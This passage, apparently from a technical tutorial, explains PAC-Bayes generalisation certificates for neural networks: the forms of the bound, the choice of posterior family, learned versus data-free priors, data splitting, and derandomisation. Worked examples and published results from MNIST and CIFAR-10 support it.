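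In the running example, with n = 1,000, KL(Q||P) = 5 and δ = 0.025, suppose the 5% error rate is an average over 150,000 drawn networks. With δ′ = 0.01, ln(200)/150,000 is 0.000035, and the first inversion raises 5% to 5.2%. The second gives a certificate of 9.5%, which holds with probability at least 0.965. If we knew the empirical error exactly, the certificate would be 9.3%. The 2 in ln(2/δ′) comes from a two-sided version of the Chernoff bound. A one-sided version would need only ln(1/δ′), but the difference here is about 0.01 percentage points.

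Drawing more networks takes more computing time but no more data. The certificate would be 12.5% with 1,000 draws and 10.2% with 10,000.

### How much noise to add

For independent Gaussians, the KL divergence is a sum over the weights:

KL(Q||P) = ½ Σ [(μ − μ₀)²/σ₀² + σ²/σ₀² − 1 + ln(σ₀²/σ²)].

Moving the mean of one weight by one prior standard deviation adds half a nat to the KL divergence. Halving the standard deviation of its noise from the prior's value adds 0.32 nats, and cutting it to a tenth adds 1.8 nats. Removing the noise altogether would make the divergence infinite. Less noise usually means fewer errors on the sample, so the best certificate balances these errors against the divergence.

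This example uses an invented network with 50 weights, 1,000 examples and invented error rates. Moving the means adds a total of 5 nats to the KL divergence. The certificates leave out the small allowance for estimating the error rate from a finite number of sampled networks.

| Posterior noise, relative to prior | Empirical error | KL divergence (nats) | Certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 15% | 5 | 21.3% |
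| 50% | 6% | 21 | 13.4% |
| 25% | 4% | 51 | 14.4% |
| 10% | 3.5% | 95 | 18.3% |

The prior's noise level, σ₀, also affects the bound. A wide prior reduces the KL divergence that comes from moving the means, but the posterior must then be noisy as well, or being narrower than the prior will add to the divergence. The analyst can't know the best σ₀ in advance, but can try several values if δ is divided among them.

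### From two hidden units to millions of weights

Langford and Caruana (2001), in *(Not) Bounding the True Error*, trained an ordinary network and then measured how far each weight could move on its own before the training error rose by more than, for example, one percentage point. They scaled these distances by a common factor and used them as the standard deviations of the posterior, so the noise itself was not trained. Their networks had two hidden units and were trained on several hundred examples. The resulting bounds were about ten times better than the best bounds for non-random networks at the time.

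Testing the weights one at a time does not work for large networks. Dziugaite and Roy (2017) explain in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks* that a single weight among millions often has almost no effect on the training error, so these tests do not show how much noise can be added to all the weights at once without raising the error much. Dziugaite and Roy instead used gradient descent on the square-root form of the bound.

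They used a two-class version of MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images, in which the network has to tell 0–4 from 5–9. They trained ordinary networks on 55,000 images to almost zero training error. They then optimised the means and the noise, starting from the trained weights rather than from the prior as in step 2 above. The prior's mean was the network's random initialisation, which gave much better bounds than a mean of zero. One reason is that swapping a network's hidden units, along with their weights, doesn't change its predictions, so many distant points in weight space represent the same classifier. Training tends to stay near the arrangement it started from, so centring the prior there avoids a penalty in the bound for picking one arrangement out of many.

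For six networks with 326,000 to 2.4 million weights, the certificates ranged from 16.1% to 22.3%. The stochastic classifiers' errors on 10,000 test images were about 3.2–3.5%, and a Chernoff bound computed from the test set was also close to 3%. The certificates were five to seven times the test error, though well below the 50% error rate of guessing. The best known upper limits on the networks' VC dimension, an older measure of how rich a family of classifiers is, were at least 26 million, so bounds based on it are useless with 55,000 examples.

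Nearly all of the looseness came from the KL divergence. The network with the 16.1% certificate had an empirical error of 2.8% and a divergence of 5,144 nats, or 0.094 per example. The divergence averages only about 0.011 nats over each of the 471,000 weights, the same as making a weight's noise 10% narrower than the prior's without moving its mean.

Dziugaite and Roy also trained a network of almost the same size on random labels. It reached 0.7% training error but 51% test error. Optimising the bound then gave a divergence of 201,131 nats and no useful certificate, which is the correct result because there was nothing to learn from random labels.

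### Three training objectives

The square-root form is loose when errors are rare, which is the usual situation for a trained network. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues compared it as a training objective with the quadratic form and with a third form, due to Niklas Thiemann and colleagues:

p ≤ q/(1 − λ/2) + K/(λ(1 − λ/2)),

with K as above. This λ form holds for all λ between 0 and 2 at once, so training can adjust λ along with the posterior. They added a fourth objective from the Bayesian literature, in which the KL divergence has a reduced weight: q + 0.1 · KL(Q||P)/n. Whatever the training objective, they computed the certificate from the kl form with the full KL divergence, using the values of m, δ and δ′ in the example above.

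They used MNIST with all ten digits and CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. The table gives the certificate, followed by the stochastic classifier's test error, for a 4-layer convolutional network on MNIST and a 15-layer one with 13 million weights on CIFAR-10. "Learned prior" means they trained the prior's mean on part of the data (half for MNIST, 70% for CIFAR-10) and computed the certificate on the rest.

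| Training objective | MNIST, data-free prior | MNIST, learned prior | CIFAR-10, learned prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic form | 21.7% / 5.1% | 1.6% / 1.0% | 18.1% / 14.6% |
| λ form | 22.0% / 4.0% | 1.9% / 1.1% | 21.2% / 14.4% |
| Square-root form | 22.8% / 8.7% | 1.7% / 1.2% | 16.7% / 14.8% |
| KL weight of 0.1 | 36.5% / 1.5% | 5.4% / 1.0% | 55.7% / 14.1% |

Learning the prior changes the certificate much more than the choice among the three PAC-Bayes objectives does. With a data-free prior, a fully connected network on MNIST had certificates between 31.6% and 33.0%, worse than those of the convolutional network.

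The λ form equals the quadratic form at the best value of λ, so the two objectives have the same minimum. Yet training on the λ form gave posteriors with a larger KL divergence and usually a lower test error, a difference that the tightness of the bounds cannot explain. A likely reason is that training did not bring λ, which started at 1, all the way to its best value.

On CIFAR-10, the square-root form gave the smallest certificates in most cases. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues attribute this to its being tighter than the quadratic form when the risk is above one quarter. That explanation does not fit the 15-layer network, whose error is about 15% and whose rescaled training loss is only about 6%. The smaller certificates may instead come from a stronger penalty on the KL divergence. At the values reached for this network, the square-root objective puts almost twice as much relative weight on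 the KL divergence as the quadratic one does. Its posterior stayed closer to a prior that was already good, with a KL divergence of 0.0003 nats per example, compared with 0.0028 for the quadratic objective.

The quadratic objective first appeared in a 2019 preprint by Rivasplata, Tankasali and Szepesvari, *PAC-Bayes with Backprop*, which reported an MNIST bound of about 2.3% with data-free priors. In the 2020 paper, which shares two of those authors, no data-free certificate on MNIST is below 21%, and all the values near 2% use learned priors. The later figures are safer to rely on.

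### The weight on the KL divergence

When the prior is far from any good network, the KL divergence dominates the training objective, and the posterior hardly moves away from the prior. A common trick is to multiply the divergence by a factor below 1 during training. The certificate remains valid as long as the final calculation uses the full divergence.

Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues tried this with a factor of one thousandth or less. For the convolutional network with a data-free prior and the quadratic objective, the test error fell from 5.1% to 3.1%, but the certificate rose from 21.7% to 28.2%. With a learned prior, the test error hardly changed, and the certificate rose from 1.6% to 3.0%.

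Less extreme factors can improve the certificate. García-Pérez and colleagues explain when they should. Each training step follows a weighted sum of two gradients, one of the empirical error and one of the KL divergence, and only the ratio of the weights affects its direction. For a closed-form bound this ratio differs from that of the kl form. They therefore differentiated the kl form directly, which is possible even though it has no explicit formula. If p is the bound at an empirical error of q, the weight on the error relative to that on K is

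ln[p(1 − q)/(q(1 − p))].

In the running example this is 0.66, so one percentage point of empirical error matters as much as 6.6 nats of KL divergence.

The substitute loss distorts the ratio as well. In their MNIST experiments, the rescaled cross-entropy was only about 0.28 times the error rate, so training underrated errors. They corrected for this by multiplying the loss by a running estimate of the ratio between the two, and in a further experiment they also tuned the factor on the KL divergence. These are the certificates for a fully connected network with a data-free prior:

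| Training objective | Uncorrected | Loss rescaled to match errors | KL factor also tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic form | 42.5% | 34.5% | 31.5% |
| q + K + √(2qK) | 33.5% | 32.9% | 31.5% |
| kl form, differentiated directly | 35.6% | 32.5% | 31.5% |

In the uncorrected runs, the second objective did best because it gives the KL divergence too little weight, which partly offset the underrated errors. Once the factor was tuned, the choice of objective no longer mattered. García-Pérez and colleagues had predicted this, since a suitable factor can give any objective the right ratio at the best posterior. The best factor can be above 1, so the term "down-weighting" is not always accurate.

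The final 31.5% is almost the same as the 31.6% that Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues reached in 2020 for this architecture, using the quadratic form and an extensive search over training settings. On MNIST, the newer objectives reduce the need for tuning but barely lower the best certificate. They made more difference on CIFAR-10 with data-free priors. Direct differentiation gave certificates of about 74–76% for three small networks of four or five layers, compared with a 90% error rate for random guessing among the ten classes. For the five-layer network, the other two objectives left the posterior at the prior, with certificates above 90%. With larger networks, all three objectives failed in this way.

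Theory gives a reason not to make the weight too small when labels are noisy. Zhu, Ohannessian and Srebro (2026), in *Overfitting and Generalizing with (PAC) Bayesian Prediction in Noisy Binary Classification*, study a learner that picks the posterior minimising

n·H(q) + λ·KL(Q||P), with H(q) = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q),

with the divergence also measured in bits. (This λ is unrelated to the one in the λ form.) The first term is roughly the number of bits needed to record which training labels the classifier gets wrong. With λ = 1, the rule gives a Bayesian posterior in which the noise level is fitted to the data.

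Suppose some posterior close to the prior has a risk of 10%. With λ = 1, there are problems on which the learner's risk tends to almost 28% as the sample grows. By their formula, the worst case is about 17% for λ = 2, and no fixed λ brings it down to 10%. The learner's risk tends to 10% if λ grows with the sample size n, but more slowly than n/log n. The best rate is about √n. If λ grows faster than n, the learner underfits, because the posterior stays too close to the prior.

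Minimising the kl form of the bound turns out to balance the two terms in about the right way. At its minimum, error and divergence have the same relative weights as in this rule with

λ = ln[(1 − q)/q] / ln[p(1 − q)/(q(1 − p))].

That is 4.4 in the running example, and it would be about 37 with 100,000 examples and the same error and divergence. It grows like √n because the gap between the bound and the empirical error shrinks like 1/√n. Strongly reducing the KL weight undoes this. On MNIST, where few labels are wrong, the reduction lowered the test error, but the theorem shows that this need not happen on noisier data. The theorem concerns the worst case and does not predict the result on any particular dataset.

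### What the Gaussian family costs

A posterior with independent Gaussian noise on each weight is convenient because the KL divergence has a closed form and sampling is easy. But it can't represent weights that have to change together, or several separate regions of good networks. In her Cambridge dissertation, *Optimal PAC-Bayes Bounds and their Variational Approximations*, Ujváry (2023) estimated how much smaller the bound could be without this restriction.

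For the λ form with λ fixed, the best posterior is the Gibbs posterior, which is the prior reweighted by e^(−nλ·loss). It has the same form as the best posterior for Catoni's bound. Nobody can sample from it exactly for a neural network, so Ujváry used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a method that moves through weight space in long steps guided by the gradient and visits regions in proportion to their probability. Computing the KL divergence also requires the average of e^(−nλ·loss) under the prior, which is unknown. She estimated this average by sampling from a series of distributions between the prior and the posterior and adding up their average losses.

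The networks were small, with 16,000 to 118,000 weights, and the priors used no data. The table gives her kl-form bounds on the error rate at 95% confidence. "Reduced MNIST" has images of 14 by 14 pixels instead of 28 by 28.

| Dataset | Independent Gaussians | Gibbs posterior (estimated) |
|---|---|---|
| Two-class MNIST, half the data | 16.0% | 13.4% |
| Two-class MNIST, all data | 16.4% | 10.8% |
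| Reduced MNIST, half the data | 24.5% | 23.8% |
| Reduced MNIST, all data | 23.8% | 18.6% |
| MNIST, half the data | 23.0% | 22.5% |
| MNIST, all data | 22.9% | 17.6% |

The gap ranges from 0.5 to 5.6 percentage points and is larger with more data. Doubling the data improved the Gibbs bounds by three to five points and left the Gaussian bounds almost unchanged. Ujváry, Flamich and colleagues (2023) also put the largest gaps at 5–6% in a later paper on the same work, *Estimating optimal PAC-Bayes bounds with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo*.

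These are estimates, and the Gibbs column does not contain valid certificates, because the allowance for a limited number of draws assumes independent samples from the right distribution and Hamiltonian Monte Carlo provides neither exactly. Ujváry thinned the samples and ran standard convergence checks, which showed no serious problem. But for two of the six datasets, the Gaussian posterior had a lower λ-form bound on the training loss than the Gibbs posterior, by about two points. This is a sign of error, since the Gibbs posterior minimises that bound by definition. Ujváry suspects that she overestimated the KL divergence, in which case the true gaps are larger. However, the dissertation elsewhere gives 20.7% instead of 22.9% for the Gaussian on full MNIST, which would shrink the gap on that dataset to three points.

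Even the Gibbs bound on full MNIST is about two and a half times the test error of 6.9%, so the Gaussian family explains only part of the looseness. Network size may matter more. Ujváry's Gaussian posterior for a network with 118,000 weights had a test error of 12.0% and a bound of 22.9%. The much larger fully connected network of Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues had a lower test error, 9.2%, but its bound was 31.6% and its divergence per example was seven times as large.

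One theoretical result also favours simple families. *On the properties of variational approximations of Gibbs posteriors* (2015) shows that the risk approaches the best achievable at the same rate when a simpler distribution replaces the Gibbs posterior, provided the KL divergence between the two is suitably limited. This result concerns the rate as data accumulate, so for a fixed sample the simpler distribution can still give a bound that is several points looser.

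### Computing cost

A posterior has twice as many parameters as an ordinary network, because each weight has a mean and a standard deviation. A gradient step takes at most twice as long as in ordinary backpropagation. The number of steps varies widely. Dziugaite and Roy trained the original network with only 20 passes through the data, then took 200,000 steps to train the posterior, each using all 55,000 images. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues used 100 passes for the posterior, plus another 100 over part of the data when they learned the prior.

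In the later work, certification requires far more computation than training. Running 150,000 networks on 60,000 images means 9 billion classifications, compared with 6 million in 100 passes of training. This is still practical for small networks, and García-Pérez and colleagues report a few minutes per run on an RTX 4090, a gaming graphics card. Searching over settings multiplies the computation, and Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues made more than 600 runs in one such experiment. Estimating the Gibbs posterior takes even more work. Ujváry had to run four long sampling chains for each of 7 to 13 distributions per dataset.

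## Choosing the prior and dividing the data

Learning the prior on half of the data can make the certificate more than ten times smaller, as it did in the MNIST results. Nearly all of this improvement comes from a smaller KL divergence. However, this leaves fewer examples for the bound, because those used to learn the prior cannot also be used to compute the empirical error.

### Why a random prior is expensive

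In the fully connected MNIST experiments of Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues, the data-free prior was centred on a network with random weights, which did no better than guessing and misclassified 88% of the test images. The posterior needed a KL divergence of about 8,300 nats from that prior to reach an error of about 9%. When they first trained the prior's mean on half of the training images, the network at the mean had an error of 2.0%, and the final posterior was only about 30 nats from the prior. The certificate fell from 31.6% to 2.8%.

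Even an analyst who knew the data distribution could not always find a good prior without looking at the sample. *On the role of data in PAC-Bayes bounds* (Dziugaite, Hsu and colleagues, 2020) starts from a result of John Langford and Avrim Blum. For a given learning algorithm, the prior with the smallest expected KL divergence, which the paper calls the oracle prior, is the average of the posteriors the algorithm would produce on different samples. If the final weights vary a lot from sample to sample, every posterior is far from this average. A prior chosen using part of the actual sample can be much closer to the posterior learned from that sample.

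In one constructed extreme case, there are 100 examples whose inputs consist mostly of noise. The algorithm adds each example to the weights of a linear classifier, with a step size of 1 for the first example, 1/2 for the second, 1/3 for the third and so on. The first 24 examples contribute about 98% of the variance that the data's noise adds to the final weights. With the oracle prior, the bound is above 100%. With the best prior that may depend on those 24 examples, the bound is about 15%, even though only 76 examples are left to compute it.

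### Dividing the data

Amiran Ambroladze, Emilio Parrado-Hernández and John Shawe-Taylor proposed data-dependent priors of this kind in 2007, and Parrado-Hernández and colleagues developed the idea in 2012. For neural networks, the usual procedure is:

1. Divide the training data at random into a prior set and a certification set.
2. Train an ordinary network on the prior set. Centre the prior on its weights and choose the width of the noise.
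3. Start the posterior at the prior and train it on all the data.
4. Count the posterior's errors on the certification set only, and insert them into the kl form.

Clerico, Deligiannidis and Doucet (2021) write out the resulting bound in *Conditionally Gaussian PAC-Bayes*. It is the kl form given earlier, except that n is now the size of the certification set, both in the denominator and inside the logarithm.

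The certificate remains valid because the prior has to be independent only of the examples used to count errors. Alquier describes the step as applying the bound conditionally on the first part of the data. Given any prior set, the prior is a fixed distribution and the certification examples are still independent draws, so the bound fails with probability at most δ over the draw of the certification set. The overall probability of failure is therefore also at most δ. The posterior may depend on both parts of the data because the bound holds for all posteriors at once.

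Splitting the data does not always help. In the running example, the certificate was 9.3% with all 1,000 examples and a KL divergence of 5. If half of the examples are used for the prior and the empirical error stays the same, the certificate rises to 9.7% even if the divergence drops to zero. But if the divergence had been 50, the certificate without a split would be 15.9%, and an even split that reduced the divergence to 5 would lower it to 11.4%. Ambroladze and colleagues observed that using data for the prior sometimes made the bound worse.

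### Validation, certification and test data

People use the term "held-out data" for three different things, and the rules for them differ:

| Set | May shape the prior | May shape the posterior | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validation set | Yes | Yes | Tuning the prior |
| Certification set | No | Yes | Empirical error in the PAC-Bayes bound |
| Test set | No | No | Plain test-set bound |

In *Learning PAC-Bayes Priors for Probabilistic Neural Networks*, Pérez-Ortiz, Rivasplata and colleagues (2021) set aside 5% of the prior set as a validation set and kept the version of the prior that did best on it. They still used these examples to train the posterior. The certificate improved on four of six datasets, for example from 31.8% to 29.1% on Bioresponse, and became slightly worse on the other two. Test error improved on three datasets and worsened on three.

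Choosing among posteriors does not require a separate data set. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues computed the certificate at several stages of the posterior's training and kept the stage with the lowest certificate, which the theorem allows. However, the allowance for estimating the error from a limited number of sampled networks holds for only one posterior at a time. To account for the selection, the analyst can draw fresh networks for the chosen posterior or divide δ′ by the number of stages.

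### Mistakes that void a certificate

Each of these lets the certification data influence something that should be independent of them:

- The analyst stops the prior's training when its error on the certification set is lowest, or uses that error to choose the prior's width or dropout rate.
- The analyst tries several splits, or several sizes of prior set, and reports the lowest certificate.
- The analyst counts errors on all the training data. If the network has memorised a prior set of 500 examples and errs on 10% of 500 others, this gives an empirical error of 5% instead of 10%.
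- The analyst fits the width of the prior to the finished posterior. Dziugaite and colleagues did this deliberately to see how much a better width could help, and labelled the result invalid. It made little difference once the prior had enough data.
- The analyst computes a PAC-Bayes bound and a test-set bound, each at the full δ, and reports the smaller one.

Dividing δ among the candidates, as before, fixes most of these problems. With C candidate priors listed in advance, this has the same effect as adding ln C nats to the KL divergence. In the running example, 100 candidates add 4.6 nats and raise the certificate from 9.3% to 10.1%. The same correction also allows early stopping on the certification set, provided the possible stopping times are fixed in advance. Dziugaite and colleagues used it for both the stopping time and the width of their priors.

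C has to include every setting the search could have selected, not just those the analyst tried. It does not have to include settings that affect only the posterior, such as its learning rate.

In *Tighter Risk Certificates*, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues argue that the correction hardly matters with 30,000 certification examples, since even 42 million combinations would add only ln(42 million)/30,000, or about 0.0006, inside the kl inversion. This would raise a certificate of 2.8% only to about 3.0%. The correction matters more with less data. Their later search on the six datasets covered 144 combinations of settings for the prior, and correcting for these raises a certificate of 29.1% to 30.4% with Bioresponse's 1,500 certification examples.

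Dziugaite and Roy (2018) avoided splitting the data. In *Data-dependent PAC-Bayes priors via differential privacy*, they proved a bound for priors learned on all the data by a differentially private method, meaning one whose output distribution hardly changes when a single example changes. The bound contains an extra term to account for using the data twice. They trained the prior with a noisy form of gradient descent that is private in the limit of a very long run. As Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues point out, they had no guarantee for a finite run, so the resulting numbers are not full certificates.

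### How much data the prior needs

A larger prior set reduces the KL divergence but leaves fewer examples over which to spread it. Dziugaite and colleagues worked out the balance for bounds that are linear in the empirical error and the divergence. Suppose a of the n examples, chosen at random, go to the prior, and the expected divergence falls from KL₀ to KL₁. The expected bound improves if

KL₀/n − KL₁/(n − a) > ln(1/δ) · [1/(n − a) − 1/n].

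For an equal split, this means KL₁ must be below (KL₀ − ln(1/δ))/2. At δ = 0.025, a divergence of 50 must fall below about 23, and a divergence of 5 below about 0.7.

In the experiments, using some of the data to train the prior always helped. The first certificates were for networks produced by ordinary training, with noise added around the final weights. The prior's training run started from the same initial weights as the main run and went through the same examples in the same order, which kept the two sets of weights close together. The best MNIST certificate was about 11%, compared with 46% in earlier work. Certificates were worse for networks trained to a lower training error, probably because the extra training moved the weights in ways that could not be predicted from the prior.

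They obtained much smaller certificates by training the posterior on the bound itself. For a fully connected network on MNIST, a data-free prior gave a certificate of 30.3% and a test error of 11.6%. Using 70% of the data for the prior reduced the certificate to 3.1% and the test error to 2.2%. With the data-free prior, they could not reproduce the 2.3% bound in *PAC-Bayes with Backprop*, even after corresponding with its authors. On CIFAR-10, the best certificate was about 23%, for a posterior with a test error of about 20%. Ordinary training of the same network gave a test error of 16%. Test error kept falling until the prior had about 90% of the data.

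The size of the dataset determines whether such a large share also gives a good certificate. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues varied the share on five tabular datasets and MNIST. Each cell of the table gives the certificate, followed by the posterior's test error.

| Dataset | Training examples | No data for prior | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bioresponse | 3,000 | 53.1% / 49.4% | 34.4% / 31.5% | 29.1% / 25.8% | 34.5% / 25.5% |
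| Spambase | 3,700 | 48.5% / 40.6% | 21.3% / 15.3% | 12.7% / 6.5% | 18.2% / 6.2% |
| Har | 8,200 | 78.9% / 75.8% | 7.2% / 6.3% | 3.7% / 2.4% | 3.7% / 1.8% |
| Mammography | 8,900 | 3.8% / 2.3% | 2.4% / 2.0% | 2.3% / 1.7% | 3.1% / 1.7% |
| Electricity | 36,200 | 44.1% / 42.7% | 24.4% / 23.4% | 23.3% / 21.2% | 22.3% / 20.1% |
| MNIST | 60,000 | 32.1% / 22.0% | 8.2% / 7.5% | 3.0% / 2.7% | 2.6% / 2.2% |

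Using 10% of the data to choose the prior brings most of the improvement. The two largest datasets have their best certificates when 90% is used for the prior, which still leaves MNIST 6,000 examples for certification. The same split leaves Bioresponse only 300, and its certificate is nine percentage points above the test error. An equal split is a reasonable default for datasets of a few thousand examples.

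The certificate also depends on how the prior is trained. On Spambase, a prior trained in the ordinary way with dropout gave a certificate of 12.6%. Training the prior by minimising the quadratic PAC-Bayes form, starting from weights of zero, gave 24.3%, even with a reduced weight on the KL divergence. That objective keeps the prior close to an uninformative starting point, which defeats the purpose of learning it. Data augmentation helps when data are scarce. When only a quarter of the MNIST training set was used, with a tenth of that quarter for the prior, training on blends of pairs of images lowered the certificate from 11.0% to 6.5%.

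### Reusing the data over several rounds

With a single split, the certificate takes no account of how many examples went into the prior. If an analyst repeats the process, turning each posterior into the prior for the next batch of data, only the size of the last batch counts. Seldin compares this to a leaky pipeline. He is also one of the authors of a proposed repair, which Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Recursive PAC-Bayes*, base on a simple identity:

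risk of Q = [risk of Q − γ · risk of P] + γ · risk of P,

where γ is a number between 0 and 1.

Suppose the analyst learns P from the first of two batches. P is the prior for the second batch, but it is also a posterior relative to the earlier data-free prior. A posterior may depend on the data, so the analyst can bound the risk of P using both batches. Only the difference in square brackets requires examples that were not used to learn P, so its bound uses the second batch. The same step then applies to the risk of P, and so on back to the first round. Neither P nor γ may depend on the later batch.

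The difference is often easier to bound than the risk itself, because its variance is small when P and Q mostly err on the same examples. For a single example and one classifier drawn from each distribution, the difference is −γ, 0, 1 − γ or 1. The ordinary kl form does not exploit the small variance, so Wu and colleagues write the difference as a weighted sum of three yes-or-no variables and apply the kl form to each.

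The experiments used MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images of the same size, with γ = 1/2. In the eight-round version, the first two batches had 469 images each and the last had 30,000. The MNIST certificate was 61.2% after the first round. Each later round halved the previous certificate and added a bound on the difference. The last round halved 16.6% and added 7.4%, giving a final certificate of about 15.8%. The first certificate contributes only 1/128 of its value to this total, about half a percentage point.

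The table again gives the certificate, then the test error. "Reference network" is a variant of the single split by Zakaria Mhammedi and colleagues. It bounds how much the posterior's error exceeds that of one ordinary network trained on the prior set, then adds a test-set bound on that network's error.

| Method | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Data-free prior | 45.7% / 33.5% | 46.4% / 38.4% |
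| Prior learned on half the data | 40.8% / 37.1% | 44.0% / 41.3% |
| The same, with reference network | 19.2% / 15.1% | 34.2% / 28.5% |
| Recursive, two rounds | 32.1% / 13.9% | 40.4% / 26.6% |
| Recursive, eight rounds | 15.8% / 9.7% | 24.2% / 19.2% |

Recursion improves on the other methods in these comparisons, where every method learns its prior by minimising a PAC-Bayes bound. It may not beat the usual procedure of using a single split and an ordinarily trained prior, with which Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues had already reached 2.8% on MNIST for a fully connected network of similar size. The experiments do not establish whether recursion would still help if each round began with ordinary training.

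### What the prior must already contain

When the prior is good, training the posterior often adds little. On Bioresponse, with a validated prior and an equal split, the posterior was less than 0.1 nats from the prior, and training it on all the data lowered the test error from 25.8% to 25.7%. Picard-Weibel, Clerico and colleagues (2025), in *How good is PAC-Bayes at explaining generalisation?*, argue that in such cases the PAC-Bayes certificate is an unnecessarily complicated test-set bound on the prior.

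Their main theorem covers bounds that depend on the posterior only through its empirical error and its divergence from the prior, such as the kl form and Catoni's form. The smallest value that any posterior can achieve for such a bound depends only on how the prior's probability is distributed over values of the empirical error. The proof starts with any posterior and redistributes its probability within each group of classifiers that have the same empirical error, in proportion to the prior. This leaves the average empirical error unchanged and cannot increase the divergence. The best posterior can therefore be found by reweighting the prior by a factor that depends only on a classifier's empirical error.

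For example, if a prior gives 1% of its probability to classifiers that make no errors on 1,000 examples, restricting it to those classifiers produces a posterior with a KL divergence of ln 100, or 4.6 nats, from the prior. At δ = 0.025, the kl form then gives a certificate of 1.2%. The certificate rises to 2.1% if the share is one in a million, and to 63% if it is 10^(−434). The architecture, the number of weights and the kind of data affect the best bound only through such shares of the prior's probability.

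This may explain why the divergence does not grow with the size of the network. In the experiments of Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues, a network with 1.7 million weights had a certificate of 2.8% on MNIST, compared with 7.1% for one with 16,100 weights, and its divergence per example was no larger. Picard-Weibel and colleagues suggest that larger networks learn better priors from the prior set, so moving the posterior away from the prior brings less improvement. The bound does not explain why the larger networks generalise better.

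A good certificate requires a prior that gives enough probability to good classifiers. For MNIST, Picard-Weibel and colleagues calculated how much probability is needed for a certificate of 1.5% with 60,000 examples and 96.5% confidence. They used an older, simpler bound by Catoni, whose penalty is linear in the KL divergence. By their theorem, the prior must give a probability of at least 5.3 × 10^(−12) to networks with a training error below about 1.65%. A numerical calculation gave a stricter requirement of 5.3 × 10^(−11) for errors below 1%.

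An uninformed prior can easily fall short of even these small shares. Guessing every label at random has a probability of less than 10^(−50,000) of achieving an error below 1.65%. Picard-Weibel and colleagues also imagine a prior that sorts the digits perfectly into ten groups and assigns the ten labels to them in random order. It gets every label right with a probability of 1 in 3.6 million, which is enough. If it sorts them into twenty groups, two for each digit, and labels each group independently, the probability is of the order of 10^(−20), which is too small.

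The last comparison depends on Picard-Weibel and colleagues' choice of bound. If the prior gives perfect classifiers a probability of 10^(−20), the divergence is 46 nats, and the kl form gives a certificate of about 0.1%, far below the target. They acknowledge that a tighter bound would require less prior probability. Their theorem still applies to the kl form, but their thresholds for MNIST do not.

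A prior can also contain good classifiers without being good on average. They give the example of two classifiers with equal prior weight, one of which is always right on 500 examples while the other is wrong on half of them. The prior's average error is 25%, yet Catoni's bound gives a certificate of 6.2% for the best posterior. No test-set bound on the prior could be that low. (For two classifiers, however, dividing δ by two and using the binomial tail gives 0.7%.)

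For neural networks, they compared published PAC-Bayes certificates with test-set bounds for the network at the centre of the prior. The certificates came from both papers by Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues. In 13 of 14 cases, the test-set bound was lower. These are five of the cases:

| Dataset | PAC-Bayes certificate | Test-set bound on the prior's mean |
|---|---|---|
| Spambase | 14.0% | 9.4% |
| Bioresponse | 31.8% | 29.1% |
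| Electricity | 22.3% | 22.9% |
| MNIST, convolutional network | 1.55% | 1.20% |
| CIFAR-10, 15 layers, 70% of data for prior | 16.7% | 15.6% |

Picard-Weibel and colleagues did not have the prior's errors on the certification set, so they reconstructed the test-set bounds from the prior's published error on the separate test set and the size of the certification set. For Spambase this exaggerates the gap. The certificate implies that the posterior erred on about 10.6% of the certification examples, compared with 8.2% of the test examples. If the prior's mean also had a 10.6% error on the certification set, its test-set bound would be about 12.6%, still below 14.0%. Picard-Weibel and colleagues also assumed 60,000 training images for CIFAR-10, which has 50,000, but correcting this changes the bounds by less than 0.1 percentage points.

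Electricity is the exception because training the posterior on all the data lowered the stochastic classifier's test error from 22.7% to 21.4%. However, this comparison did not use the best available prior. When Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues selected the prior with a validation set, its mean had a test error of 20.5%. The same reconstruction then gives a test-set bound of 21.3%, below the new PAC-Bayes certificate of 22.1%.

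One reply to the objection is that the two methods certify different classifiers. A test-set bound applies to a network that was not trained on the certification examples, whereas the PAC-Bayes posterior was trained on all the data. The extra training is an advantage only if it lowers the risk by more than the PAC-Bayes bound adds. In the published cases it rarely did, because training the prior on thousands of examples had already produced networks that were hard to improve.

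Dziugaite and colleagues also reply that a bound with a learned prior helps explain generalisation, whereas a test-set bound only shows that a classifier generalises. They argue that the learned-prior bound links generalisation to stability, because it is small only when training on part of the data largely determines the final weights. Picard-Weibel and colleagues answer that this leaves out the main step, since the network trained on the prior set must already generalise to the certification set, and the bound does not explain why it does.

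A more direct response is to use data-free priors that favour compressible networks. Sanae Lotfi and colleagues obtained small certificates this way in 2022, without using any examples to learn the prior's mean. Picard-Weibel and colleagues accept these certificates but attribute them to the insight about compression, not to PAC-Bayes itself. They recommend building such knowledge about which classifiers generalise into the bound and the training objective. Their theorem also does not rule out bounds that use more than the average empirical error, such as those that also use its variance.

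## Certificates for ordinary, non-random models

The PAC-Bayes theorem bounds the average risk of classifiers drawn from the posterior, but most people deploy a single fixed model. *A Framework for PAC-Bayes Derandomization* (Leblanc and Germain, 2025) gives the example of breast cancer diagnosis, where a patient needs one consistent answer and predictions that changed between runs would erode trust.

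With continuous weights, we can't certify the deployed network by concentrating the posterior on it, because the KL divergence would be infinite. Derandomisation instead keeps the stochastic classifier and bounds how far the deployed network can differ from it. Another approach is to allow only models that can be written in a finite code, so that a single model can have positive prior probability.

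### From the average to a single classifier

Leblanc and Germain start from an exact relation between the two risks. Let h be the fixed classifier. Let a be the average error of classifiers drawn from Q on the inputs that h labels correctly, and b their average error on the inputs that h mislabels. If a and b differ, then

risk of h = (risk of Q − a)/(b − a).

In the earlier example, Q put 51% of its weight on a classifier that errs on 20% of inputs and 49% on one that never errs, so the randomised classifier's risk is 10.2%. For the majority vote, a is 0 and b is 0.51, so the vote's risk is 10.2%/0.51, or 20%. In any weighted vote, b is at least one half and a is at least zero, so the vote's risk is at most twice the randomised classifier's.

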